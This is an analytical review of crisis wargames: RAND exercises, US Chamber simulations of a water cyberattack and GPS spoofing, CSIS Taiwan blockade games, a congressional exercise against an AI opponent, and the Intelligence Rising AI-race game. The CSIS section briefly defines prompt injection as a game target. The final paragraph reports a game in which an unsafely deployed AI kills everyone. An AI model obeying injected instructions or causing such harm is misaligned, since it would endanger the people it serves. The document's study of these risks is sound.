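RAND has also looked at what these organizations could do before a crisis. For *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) reviewed the literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and drew on five tabletop exercises that RAND had designed. They looked for actions feasible under current laws and market conditions, and grouped them into three roles.

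| Role | Who could fill it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manage technical and operational risks | AI developers, cloud providers, companies that use AI | A separate AI risk team; a formal route for escalating problems; documented safety cases |
| Reward safer products | Large purchasers, investors, insurers, industry consortia | Safety criteria in procurement and due diligence |
| Support social stability and public trust | Employers, unions, charities, professional bodies, community organizations | Retraining; stronger local resilience; credible information about AI |

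The advice on managing risks is the most concrete. A small company that merely uses AI could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing where it uses AI, sorting those uses by risk and making sure a person can override the important ones. A hospital with such a list would know within minutes which of its tasks had stopped when an AI service failed. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted similar information for an entire country, which nobody could compile unless individual organizations had listed their own AI uses. A formal escalation route might also have sped up OpenAI's warning to Services Australia.

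Purchasers and insurers can put pressure on developers without waiting for a new law, but their influence has limits. An insurer needs a record of past losses to set a sensible price, and there have been few serious AI accidents so far. A hospital can demand safety documents from its supplier only if it could plausibly buy from someone else. Investors may prefer a developer that moves fast, at least until something goes wrong.

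Supporting public trust is the vaguest of the three roles. Workers who would ignore a minister or a chief executive may listen to a union because it is free to disagree with both. If an employer uses the union to pass on reassurance that later proves false, the union may lose the trust that lets it reach workers.

Cibralic and colleagues drew these roles from the literature, interviews and exercises together, so the five exercises aren't a separate test of them. RAND also asked how business and civil society could help, which favored a positive answer, and it concluded that they could play "critical roles". It is easier to check whether a particular company has an inventory of its AI systems, which an auditor could do in an afternoon.

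### A cyberattack on Springfield's water

The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, a charitable affiliate of the country's largest business lobby, has tried this kind of exercise with local leaders, in partnership with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. *Dallas Strategic Simulation AAR* (Mendizabal and D'Intino, 2026) describes the initial pilot in Springfield, Illinois, and a later simulation in Texas. Mendizabal and D'Intino insist that these "strategic simulations" are not tabletop exercises, although participants talk through a developing scenario, much as they would in a tabletop exercise.

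In the Springfield exercise, a cyber incident disrupted the city's water system. Participants had to deal with the technical fault and then with its effects on public health, local businesses and public confidence. A water utility can isolate an infected computer by itself, but other people decide whether restaurants open, schools send children home or a dialysis clinic moves its patients. They need to know whether the water is safe before customers or patients arrive.

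The main lesson was that "capacity exists, but coordination lags". Businesses, agencies and community leaders could all have contributed, but their resources were hard to use without clear routes for communication and decisions. This is believable, and similar to what ISIS Malaysia saw when government agencies worked separately. But Mendizabal and D'Intino give no example of an unused resource or a message that failed to arrive, so readers can't tell whether the players had bad plans, lacked time or didn't know one another.

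A workshop with a different sponsor and subject gives their explanation some support. The Marconi Society (2026), a communications technology nonprofit, brought experts together to discuss keeping the internet running. Two of the workshop's themes were that failures come from hidden dependencies and that human and institutional failures matter as much as technical ones. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that a city could check for hidden dependencies of its own. If a local chamber of commerce keeps its emergency contacts in an online document and its office phones use the internet, one internet outage will cut off both. A printed list and an agreed meeting place would be no-regret measures.

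The Marconi Society's workshop also concluded that resilience "only exists if it is tested and rehearsed". That is too strong, since an untested backup generator may still start, but testing can reveal problems. For example, contact lists go out of date when people change jobs, and an organizer can find the outdated entries by calling every number.

### Unreliable clocks in Dallas-Fort Worth

For the second simulation, the Foundation worked with the Dallas Regional Chamber and set the crisis during the 2026 football World Cup. GPS and timing systems kept operating but supplied unreliable data, which caused confusion in transport, logistics and communications.

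GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A receiver compares signals from several satellites to work out its position and the time. Many mobile networks use this time to stop neighboring masts from interfering with each other, and power companies use it to compare measurements from distant substations. Small errors matter because radio signals travel 300 meters in a millionth of a second.

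If someone drowns out the satellite signals with noise, receivers lose them and report a fault, and well-designed equipment switches to a backup clock. If someone broadcasts a convincing false signal, a receiver may report no fault, and the backup clock never takes over. Many emergency arrangements have the same weakness. Generators start when the power goes off, and contracts often excuse late delivery when a service is unavailable, but incorrect data triggers neither response.

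When a system stops, everyone who uses it also finds out at about the same time, whereas bad data appears at each organization as a separate small anomaly, usually with an innocent explanation. In an invented example, a trucking company, a bus operator and a mobile network all depend on GPS. Regional interference occurs on one day in 100 and always causes odd readings at all three. On any other day, each has a 10% chance of odd readings for a local reason, such as a faulty receiver.

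Over 10,000 days, the trucking company will see odd readings on all 100 days with interference and on about 990 of the other 9,900. When its dispatcher sees odd readings, the chance that the whole region is affected is only 100 in 1,090, or 9%. If the dispatcher calls the bus operator and it has odd readings too, the chance rises to about 50%, because separate local faults would affect both companies on only about 99 of those 9,900 days. If the mobile network operator also reports odd readings, the chance rises to 91%.

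Suppose halting deliveries for a day costs the trucking company $100,000, while driving with false positions during regional interference costs it $500,000. The company should halt when the chance of interference is above 20%. At 9%, the dispatcher is right to carry on, and so are the managers at the other two organizations if they face similar costs. One phone call would change the decision, but coordination fails because nobody has much reason to call. Each thinks the fault is probably local and may not want to reveal it.

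The calculation assumes that local faults are independent. If all three organizations had bought the same defective model of receiver, their reports would be much weaker evidence of regional interference. Still, the strongest evidence may come from comparing reports across organizations, which none of them can do alone. When a system stops outright, each organization can tell that something is wrong without the comparison.

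Recovery is also harder after a day of bad timing data than after a clean stop, when staff can usually return to the last good record. Staff first have to work out when the errors began, and companies that choose different starting points will disagree about which deliveries or payments to check.

Two of Mendizabal and D'Intino's early takeaways are that ambiguity is "the real stress test" and that there is often no clear moment when a problem becomes a crisis. The organizers had removed that moment by choosing a system that would not fail outright, but the officials in RAND's European games also had trouble telling when a problem had become a crisis. A local agreement could set a simple threshold. For example, any organization with unexplained timing errors could call a shared number, and two reports within an hour could trigger a conference call.

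Another takeaway, "Continuity matters more than certainty", is riskier advice. A delivery company may do well to keep moving with paper maps, but a water plant that can't trust its chlorine readings may need to stop supplying drinking water until someone tests it by hand. The trucking company in the example also counted only its own losses. If false positions could send a truck carrying chemicals down the wrong road, the potential harm to other people would justify halting at a much lower probability than 20%.

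### Allowing for the sponsors

The emphasis on continuity suits the sponsor, because businesses lose money when they close and the Foundation describes its aim as protecting communities' economic strength. The Foundation also wants companies to have a defined place in emergency planning, and the simulations led to that recommendation. Mendizabal works for the Foundation and D'Intino for the Boston Consulting Group, so the organizers are reporting on their own simulations. The finding that coordination "needs to be practiced" also gives chambers across the country a reason to buy the tools the Foundation is now developing to help them run more simulations.

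The organizers also began with the conclusion they later reported, that relationships and coordination matter. They designed the simulations to build both, on the premise that a community's response depends on them. They claim that coordination breaks down fastest when people need it most, but they don't report comparing the same group under mild and severe pressure, which they would have needed to do to show this.

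RAND paid for the 26 games itself, from operating income, unrestricted gifts and its investment fund, so no client commissioned them. But RAND has an interest in showing that its games are useful, and some of the people who design games also write recommendations. Girven, for example, worked on the games, the synthesis of their results and the report on roles outside government.

The reasoning about bad data holds up even if we allow heavily for these interests, because it doesn't rely on anything the players said. The recommendation to list AI systems and name a responsible executive also holds up, because following it costs little and doesn't require anyone to hire RAND. The Springfield lesson can be accepted provisionally. A skeptic could test it by phoning 20 restaurants and clinics in the city and asking who would tell them that the water was unsafe. If most of them knew, the lesson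 would look doubtful.

### Who spoke for the public

An exercise can include "civil society" in several ways. A union leader may play a union leader or a general, or an analyst who has never belonged to a union may play the union leader. In the last case, the analyst might accept a retraining deal that real members would vote down, and the record would show that labor had agreed.

RAND's 26 games had participants from civil society, and the Business and Civil Society scenario had roles for civic leaders, but those participants may not have filled those roles. Other accounts of the series suggest that civic groups were at best a small minority. Girven's 2025 account mentions policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, but not civic groups. A RAND retreat in May 2026 included a "cyber surprise" exercise. Sunnylands (2026), the California retreat center that hosted it, lists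 security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff, researchers and leaders of AI companies, but again no civic groups.

Organizers elsewhere have recruited more widely. A forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, quotes an account of five exercises about how a second Trump administration might use its power. The 175 participants included labor leaders, faith leaders, grassroots activists and executives, as well as former governors and generals. Their roles ranged from cabinet secretaries and military officers to the news media and "elements of civil society". Participants and roles are listed separately, so it is unclear whether people played roles that matched their own professions.

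AidData's *Simulating U.S. grand strategy to train current and future policy leaders* describes simulations of competition with China in which leaders of nongovernmental organizations take part alongside officials and executives, "not as observers, but as decision-makers". A real charity director knows how many volunteers would turn up on a Sunday and which promises the board would refuse to honor. Unlike an analyst playing the part, the director can also keep in touch with the other players afterwards on the charity's behalf.

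Community leaders joined businesses and government in the Chamber Foundation's simulations, but Mendizabal and D'Intino don't name the leaders' organizations. Local chambers of commerce were the partners in both places, so the chambers' members and contacts were probably easier to recruit than tenants' groups or stadium cleaners.

Recruiting real civic leaders would improve an exercise, but a few leaders are not a representative sample of the public. A union president can say whether the union would call a strike and make a fair guess about whether members would support it, but has no special knowledge of whether other residents would boil their water, empty the supermarkets or ignore the warning. If a player predicts that the public will panic, other players may treat that opinion as fact when they make decisions. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI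 Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes AI executives rehearsing for a public revolt. They face the same difficulty if nobody from the public takes part.

Organizers in a city like Springfield could get better evidence for little money. While the leaders decide what to announce, staff could send the draft warning to a few hundred randomly chosen residents, clearly marked as part of an exercise, and ask what they would do in the next hour. People don't always do what they say they would, but their answers would at least show whether they understood the message. If a third thought boiling the water would remove a chemical, the leaders could rewrite the warning before the exercise ended.

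## Wargames on a blockade of Taiwan, its energy supply and attacks on infrastructure abroad

Taiwan, an island of 23 million people, imports 97 or 98% of its energy, and China, which claims the island, has practiced blockading it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run 26 wargames on such a blockade. CSIS used rules and numbers to calculate, week by week, how many ships would reach Taiwan and how much electricity the island would have left. In most crisis exercises, organizers instead judge the effects of players' decisions as they go or script them in advance.

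### Twenty-six blockades

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian (2025) describes the games he designed with Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. In the scenario, China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan in 2028 and orders ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Commercial traffic ceases, and Taiwan decides to resist. The designers then varied how much force each side would use.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
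|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board and seize merchant ships without firing | Taiwan uses force only in and near its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that board or attack ships in the zone |
| 3 | Open attacks on merchant ships and their escorts at sea | US forces join the fighting inside the zone |
| 4 | Strikes on Taiwan, US forces and possibly Japan | US strikes outside the zone, including on mainland China |

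The designers skipped pairings in which one side was strong enough to make the result obvious. In 21 games they fixed both sides' levels, and in the other five they let the players choose. They also varied other assumptions between games. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) lists several, including whether Japan fought, how lethal Chinese missiles were and whether Taiwan had bought extra cargo ships.

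Each turn represented one week. The designers calculated which merchant ships were available, how much of their cargo got through, and then how the deliveries affected Taiwan's electricity and economy. The players saw the results and made decisions for the next week. A game could last up to 20 turns.

The designers used three methods to decide what got through the blockade. When China used little force, they estimated how many ships it would find and stop. When merchant ships sailed with escorts, they used separate rules to weigh Chinese attacks against the convoy's defenses. For a wider war, they used a wargame from their earlier study of an invasion. They had published that study's methods and assumptions. The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) notes that this is unusual because most such games are classified.

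Taiwan could defeat a blockade that used only China's coast guard and militia, but it struggled once China used submarines and mines. Without US forces, it lost 40% of inbound ships, even when it made a maximum effort and received American munitions. These losses compound because a sunken ship also misses all its later voyages. If every inbound trip carries a 40% risk and the return trip is safe, a fleet of 100 ships makes 60 deliveries on its first voyage, 36 on its second and 22 on its third. Without replacements, the fleet makes about 150 deliveries in total, or 1.5 per ship.

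### How long the fuel lasts

In every scenario, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about ten days. Without new supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. The designers also calculated a "zero baseline", in which nothing gets through. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), coal runs out slightly later, in week 9, when electricity falls to 20% of its normal level, enough only for emergency services. By week 26, the oil is gone and electricity is down to 16%.

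The 20% figure is roughly consistent with Taiwan's fuel mix. Taiwan generates almost half of its electricity from imported gas and another 30% from coal, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). Without gas and coal, a little over 20% remains.

The players had almost no influence on the study's most alarming number, the ten days until Taiwan runs out of gas. Taiwan stores about ten days' worth, and no tanker arrived in time in any of the games. If the study had assumed that Taiwan halved its gas use on the first day, the stock would have lasted 20 days, but the island would have lost about a quarter of its electricity immediately.

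The way reports summarize the stocks also matters. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, a separate project, groups coal and gas together, giving Taiwan less than two months of reserves for them and six months for crude oil. Ten days of gas fits that description, but a planner who had read only that summary might expect the gas plants to keep running for most of the second month.

The designers compared the zero baseline with two other futures. Taiwan would still have 80% of its electricity in week 8 if it had built up its stocks and made other preparations, but only 20% if it had pursued a greener energy policy. The 20% result could mislead people who see only its label, "More Green Energy". In that version, Taiwan gives up coal and nuclear power and relies heavily on gas, the fuel that runs out first. The result is a good argument against depending on gas, but it provides little evidence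 about wind turbines, which don't need shipped fuel.

### From a lost convoy to an idle factory

At the launch, the designers described one game in which both sides played at level 3. China attacked ships at sea, and US and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys, but neither side attacked the other's territory.

Commercial ships from around the world sailed only as far as Japan, because their owners would not risk the crossing to Taiwan. Workers in Japanese ports moved the goods onto ships that the United States and Taiwan controlled. These ships followed Japan's southern islands, staying in Japanese territorial waters, where China was reluctant to attack, and then sprinted to Taiwan from Yonaguni, the last island in the chain.

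China intercepted some of the early convoys. In one week no convoy sailed, no cargo arrived, and electricity production fell to 35% of its peacetime level. If emergency services needed 20 percentage points of that, as the zero baseline suggests, the homes, offices and factories that normally use the other 80 points were left with 15, less than a fifth of their usual supply.

A government in that position has to ration power. An FDD report quoted by Fox News describes a choice between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). At 20%, all manufacturing stops, according to a Defense News article excerpted in Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025). At 35%, some factories could run, but only if officials had decided beforehand which ones. Cancian recommends planning this in advance and warns that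 a free-for-all would undermine the government's legitimacy.

In this game the convoys eventually got through, and by week 20 electricity and imports were back to 100%. More than 100 merchant ships were lost. Each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and there were thousands of casualties.

Stopping Taiwan's factories would affect industries worldwide. TSMC makes more than 60% of the world's contract-manufactured chips and over 90% of the most advanced ones, and Cancian says comparable factories elsewhere could take a decade to build. The games' designers did not model the world economy, and the losses they cite come from other researchers. The Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade without lethal force would cost $2 trillion in a year, and Bloomberg estimated that a war would cost $10 trillion. Neither the games nor these estimates show when AI companies would run short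 of chips, because that would depend on the companies' existing stocks, which the games did not require anyone to count.

### What the rules add

FDD also ran its own two-day exercise on Taiwan's energy in July 2025. Security experts from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, Australia and Britain discussed how China might use cyberattacks, economic pressure and bureaucratic obstacles to disrupt gas and coal imports, according to FDD (2025). Discussion suits that kind of pressure because it is hard to write a rule for how long a customs official can delay a tanker. However, if the participants decide that Taiwan would give in after a month, another group can only agree or disagree.

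Readers can use published numbers to find mistakes and judge whether they matter. Cancian considers supplying Taiwan with four large submarines that carry 500 tons each and 12 smaller ones that carry 200 tons each, all on eight-day round trips. He calculates deliveries of 650 tons a day, or 1.5% of the island's minimum needs. With those assumptions, the correct figure is 550 tons, or 1.3%. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that submarines are useless for this job.

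Repeating a game also reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Playing 26 times can show whether Japan's participation matters more than the number of cargo ships. But if the designers have overestimated the interceptors on American warships, the same mistake will affect every game with a convoy battle, and the agreement between games will make the result look more reliable than it is.

The fixed games also can't show whether leaders would escalate, because the rules gave players no way to do so. The designers inferred the pressure to escalate from the heavy losses on both sides. The five free-play games are better evidence because the players made the decisions. They were generally reluctant to escalate, but they answered what they saw as escalation with small escalations of their own. Two of the five games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles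 hitting Guam and Japan. In others, the teams found a way to de-escalate.

Two out of five is too small a sample to estimate how often a real blockade would lead to war. Heginbotham also recalled at the launch that teams often looked for an exit and wondered, "will the game controllers let us". Whether a crisis ended peacefully therefore depended partly on which offers the controllers considered acceptable, which they could not work out from fuel tables.

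### Objections and replies

Four specialists who had played at least a short version of the game discussed it at the launch. Jacob Heim, a RAND researcher, objected to treating a blockade and an invasion as separate problems. He had played on the Chinese side, and his team was willing to take more risks in the blockade if it thought it could fall back on an invasion. The fixed games exclude this reasoning. According to the report, a real blockade would probably not stay at one level, but holding the levels constant lets analysts see who has the advantage at each and who would want to change it.

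Heim's experience also points to a difficulty with any game about Beijing's choices. His team's boldness depended on what an American analyst believed about China's chances in an invasion. The designers avoid part of this problem by asking what would happen if China chose a certain level of force, without estimating how likely China is to use that force or to blockade Taiwan at all. This is a fair defense of the fixed games, but not of the free-play games, in which people had to guess what Chinese leaders would do.

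Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, questioned the use of convoys, which he described as a Second World War tactic against submarines that had to come within two or three thousand yards of their targets. He would spread the merchant ships out and concentrate on defending the chokepoints near Taiwan. Heginbotham replied that warships would still have to be close enough to shoot down missiles aimed at the merchant ships. Swift agreed that the ships needed protection but still preferred his own approach. The disagreement matters because the convoy rules largely determine how many tankers arrive, and so how much electricity Taiwan has. The designers could test Swift's idea by writing rules for dispersed ships and replaying the scenario.

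The most serious gap is that the designers assume Taiwan's people will resist, even though a blockade would succeed if the population gave in. Heim called Taiwan's breaking point "fundamentally unknowable". Cancian writes that the evidence on Taiwanese willingness to resist is inconclusive, and the project deliberately does not forecast surrender. It reports losses, imports and economic effects, and leaves readers to judge the political outcome.

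The 20-week games can't show that Taiwan would last 20 weeks, because they don't measure morale, though inventing a score for it would have been less honest. The report's reassuring finding on food has the same limit. Taiwan has enough food because it grows some, stores a lot and needs few ships to bring in the rest. But with electricity at 20%, families might have plenty of rice and no reliable way to cook it or keep other food cold, and tonnages don't show how long they would put up with that.

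Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, doubted that the United States should fight over a blockade, a question on which the designers take no position. She still supported several of their recommendations, such as securing enough tankers and trained sailors and planning how governments would insure ships in dangerous waters. These measures would also help with disruptions in the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz. They are close to no-regret actions because a government can justify them without first deciding whether to defend Taiwan.

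### Congress against an AI opponent

A blockade could also cause problems at American ports. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. Representatives and their staff played US officials, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. Its developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

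The scenario opens in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantines Taiwan. US officials cannot tell whether China is applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade. They also learn that Chinese hackers seem to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would use to deploy. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private companies that run them, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

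In the game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved AI and data, and included stolen login details, false sensor readings, logistics software and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker). A side won at a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

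In the first move, the lawmakers spread their defenses widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second move, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the government. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo. Corrupting their data could send supplies to the wrong place while the cranes and trains kept running.

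CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker moves toward whatever the defender neglects. The scoring rule practically guarantees this. Suppose there are ten targets, each side has 20 tokens, and the attacker sees the defenses before it moves. If the defender puts two tokens on every target, the attacker can win four targets by putting five on each. If the defender puts five tokens on each of four targets, the attacker needs only three apiece to win the other six. A better defense reduces the number of targets lost but cannot save them all.

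Each token in the game protects only one target, whereas a real defense such as stronger login checks can protect a port, a railway and a software company at the same time. The game is still useful for showing lawmakers that they cannot defend everything equally, but they cannot use it to estimate how many ports China could close.

CSIS also says the exercise showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. The agent's attacks resembled those of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has spent years gaining access to American infrastructure. But this was to be expected, because the agent's developers had trained it on records of past Chinese operations. To test the imitation, they would have to compare its choices with Chinese operations that were not in its training data.

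It is unclear what divided the players. Reporters had to leave before play began so that lawmakers could speak freely, and CSIS describes the moves of a single US team without mentioning disagreements. The fullest public reaction came from Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the members' participation. He was not sure that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were "fully utilizing" such AI agents to study how an opponent might respond, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). He also called Taiwan "ill-prepared", militarily and against cyberattacks, and wanted to explore including cyber weapons in foreign military sales.

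The designers list more needs. They want Congress to renew the law on sharing information about cyber threats for a long period, instead of relying on more short extensions, and to extend cybersecurity grants to states and cities. They also want federal agencies to map the commercial software, cloud services and AI systems on which a military deployment depends. This map would be useful whoever the attacker was. CSIS also suggests that Congress work with think tanks to test draft laws against AI opponents. CSIS is itself a think tank and would gain work from this proposal.

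Earlier CSIS games on deadly cyberattacks had shown that policymakers had "no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict", according to Harding and Dickson in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. In October 2026, the organizers of another Taiwan exercise drew attention to attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*. Such attacks are designed to stay below whatever threshold a government has set.

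### Sharing scarce resources in California

If attacks slowed a deployment through West Coast ports, state and local officials would have to divide electricity, fuel, trucks and police escorts between the departing troops and supplies and the hospitals and water plants near the ports. RAND's 2025 WEST ROOK wargame dealt with this problem by testing how state and local officials in California, together with federal partners, set priorities under stress, according to RAND's *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026). RAND does not report in its short description which needs the players put first.

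The problem differs from Taiwan's because the fuel and power may be physically available but claimed by two authorities. In an invented example, a cyberattack blacks out a port city, and the utility can restore 100 megawatts tonight and another 50 tomorrow. The port and its rail yard need 60 megawatts to load military cargo, and hospitals and water plants need 70. Together they need 30 megawatts more than the utility can restore tonight, so federal and state officials could spend the night arguing about whether the military or public health should come first.

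If the ships are not due to sail for three days, the utility can supply the hospitals and water plants tonight and the port tomorrow, so nobody needs to argue over which comes first. But to plan this, the military would have to share the sailing date, which it may treat as secret, and the county would have to share which hospital generators are about to fail. If the ships have to leave at dawn, sharing that information will not be enough, and someone will need the legal authority to decide who gets power first.

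## Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game in which players act as governments and AI companies that compete to build the most advanced AI. They rarely manage to slow down together. The game is about the difficulty of checking a promise to stop developing more powerful AI, when the work takes place on computers that rivals can't inspect. This is much harder than checking the figures that a port and a hospital share when planning for a blackout, because each can look at the other's ships or fuel tanks.

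### From free role-play to fixed rules

The idea came from a three-person role-play at Oxford in 2017, which "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Shahar Avin and others began developing their own version there in 2018.

At first, players could take almost any role and try anything. A facilitator, acting as the control cell, decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with between three and 70 players. The results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked, and the games differed too much for anyone to find patterns.

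In 2019 the designers introduced fixed teams, scores and a technology tree, a chart of discoveries that players must make in order. An online version followed during the pandemic. The game typically has four teams, representing two governments and two companies, and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). RAND's cabinet games take at most half as long.

### One turn

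A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

Each team first assigns its AI "talent", a score representing researchers, data and computing power. Basic research unlocks the next level of the technology tree, while products bring in money or influence. Safety research uses the same talent, so a team that pursues it falls behind in other areas.

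Each team also devises and takes two policy actions, such as offering visas to foreign researchers, hacking a rival or proposing a treaty. At least one action must be public, but the team can keep the other action and its research secret.

The facilitator then rules on the results, often by rolling six-sided dice and counting each five or six as a success. In the 2019 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If a single success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time and one with four units succeeds 80% of the time. As one might expect, players spend much of the game trying to poach one another's researchers.

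The goal is "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if it develops such a system safely. It can also win by keeping its military, diplomatic, cyber or financial score at least three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

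### Forty-three games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, academics, think tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies, usually in groups of eight to 12. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

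Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For the study, Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator reminders from their own forms. The three facilitators then listed what they remembered and sorted it into 12 clusters.

Racing was the most consistent pattern. When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another, and they tended to neglect safety until the end. Governments usually backed their own country's companies. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

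Cybersecurity often decided who won. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and a team that had led for hours could lose its advantage in the last turn because a rival had copied its work. The facilitators found that a buildup of cyber power could be more destabilizing than a military one, perhaps because teams could hide it.

Sudden crises also changed the course of games. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly because of the competition for computing power. This slowed AI development but did not stop it. American elections, which the facilitator decides partly by dice, could end a policy that other teams had relied on. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen from seven out of ten to two or three.

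Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and teams often broke it.

### Why teams that want to slow down speed up

Such an agreement can fail even between two companies that would both prefer to keep it, as the invented example in the table shows. Each would most like both to slow down, because rushed AI may be unsafe. If only one races, it gains a lead but risks an accident, while the other faces the same risk without the lead. Higher numbers in the table are better.

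| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company A knew that B would slow down, A would slow down too, since a payoff of 4 is better than 3. If A expected B to race, it would race too, since 2 is better than 0. If A thinks the chance that B will slow down is *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Slowing down is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

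Now suppose each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other wants to win at any cost and will race in secret whatever it promises. The chance that the other will slow down is then at most 60%. Slowing down is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so both companies race and get 2 each. If they had trusted each other, both would have kept the agreement and got 4. When each company later discovers that the other was racing, it will think its suspicion was justified.

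More talking doesn't help much, because a company that planned to cheat would make the same promises. But even fairly weak inspections can help. Suppose inspectors have a 25% chance of catching a secret project early enough for the other company to resume racing without losing ground. Slowing down is then worth 2.6 and racing 2.45, so both companies do better by keeping the agreement.

The result is sensitive to the size of the prize. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, even companies that fully trusted each other would be tempted to cheat. Inspectors would then have to catch more than a third of secret projects in time.

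In Intelligence Rising, after the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheats, which can happen even if most players are honest. If each of four teams independently has a 25% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 68%. The secret question may also prompt some of the cheating by giving the idea to players who had not considered it.

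### What the rules reward

The slides list ways for a team to win and ways for everyone to lose, but no way for everyone to win. This makes racing more valuable, much like changing the 3 in the table to a 5. Cybersecurity is also important partly because the rules make cyber power one of the four scores that can win the game outright.

The facilitators found that governments reacted slowly and were usually dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players' failure to act early is therefore a limited finding, because the designers had chosen how fast the problems would arrive.

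In the games, players representing China's government tended to prioritise safe AI, and Chinese companies cooperated closely with the state. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning the race, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. However, the rules made it easier for China to take control of its companies than for the United States, whose government had to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts. Most players also came from Europe and the United States, so the games are better evidence of how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders than of what those leaders would do.

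No team delayed the deployment of transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns. This result is harder to attribute to the rules, because the facilitator explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost every game. Many of the players worried about AI safety in real life, so they weren't just acting on their own opinions. Still, they faced the choice at the end of a long session, with victory one step away and no real people at risk. An executive facing real consequences might hesitate longer.

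### What the designers concede

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the games toward particular stories. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and regularly compared notes, so their recollections are not independent. They were paid for some of the games, though roughly half were free.

The players were mostly young, well educated and affluent, and many already took an interest in AI risk. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be especially concerned about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also admit that their focus on large companies left little room for the startups that were developing some of the best AI products.

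The records have two further problems. The form asked facilitators to rate 11 themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, so they may have remembered those themes more easily than anything the form left out. The study also mostly describes frequency in phrases like "in most games", so readers can't tell whether a pattern appeared in 25 games or 40.

The game's purpose is another reason for caution. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Gruetzemacher, who ran it, said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and an hour into the game the facilitator warned that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Nobody invested in safety that turn.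 In the game's 2027, one team deployed a system it wasn't sure was safe, and the AI killed everyone.

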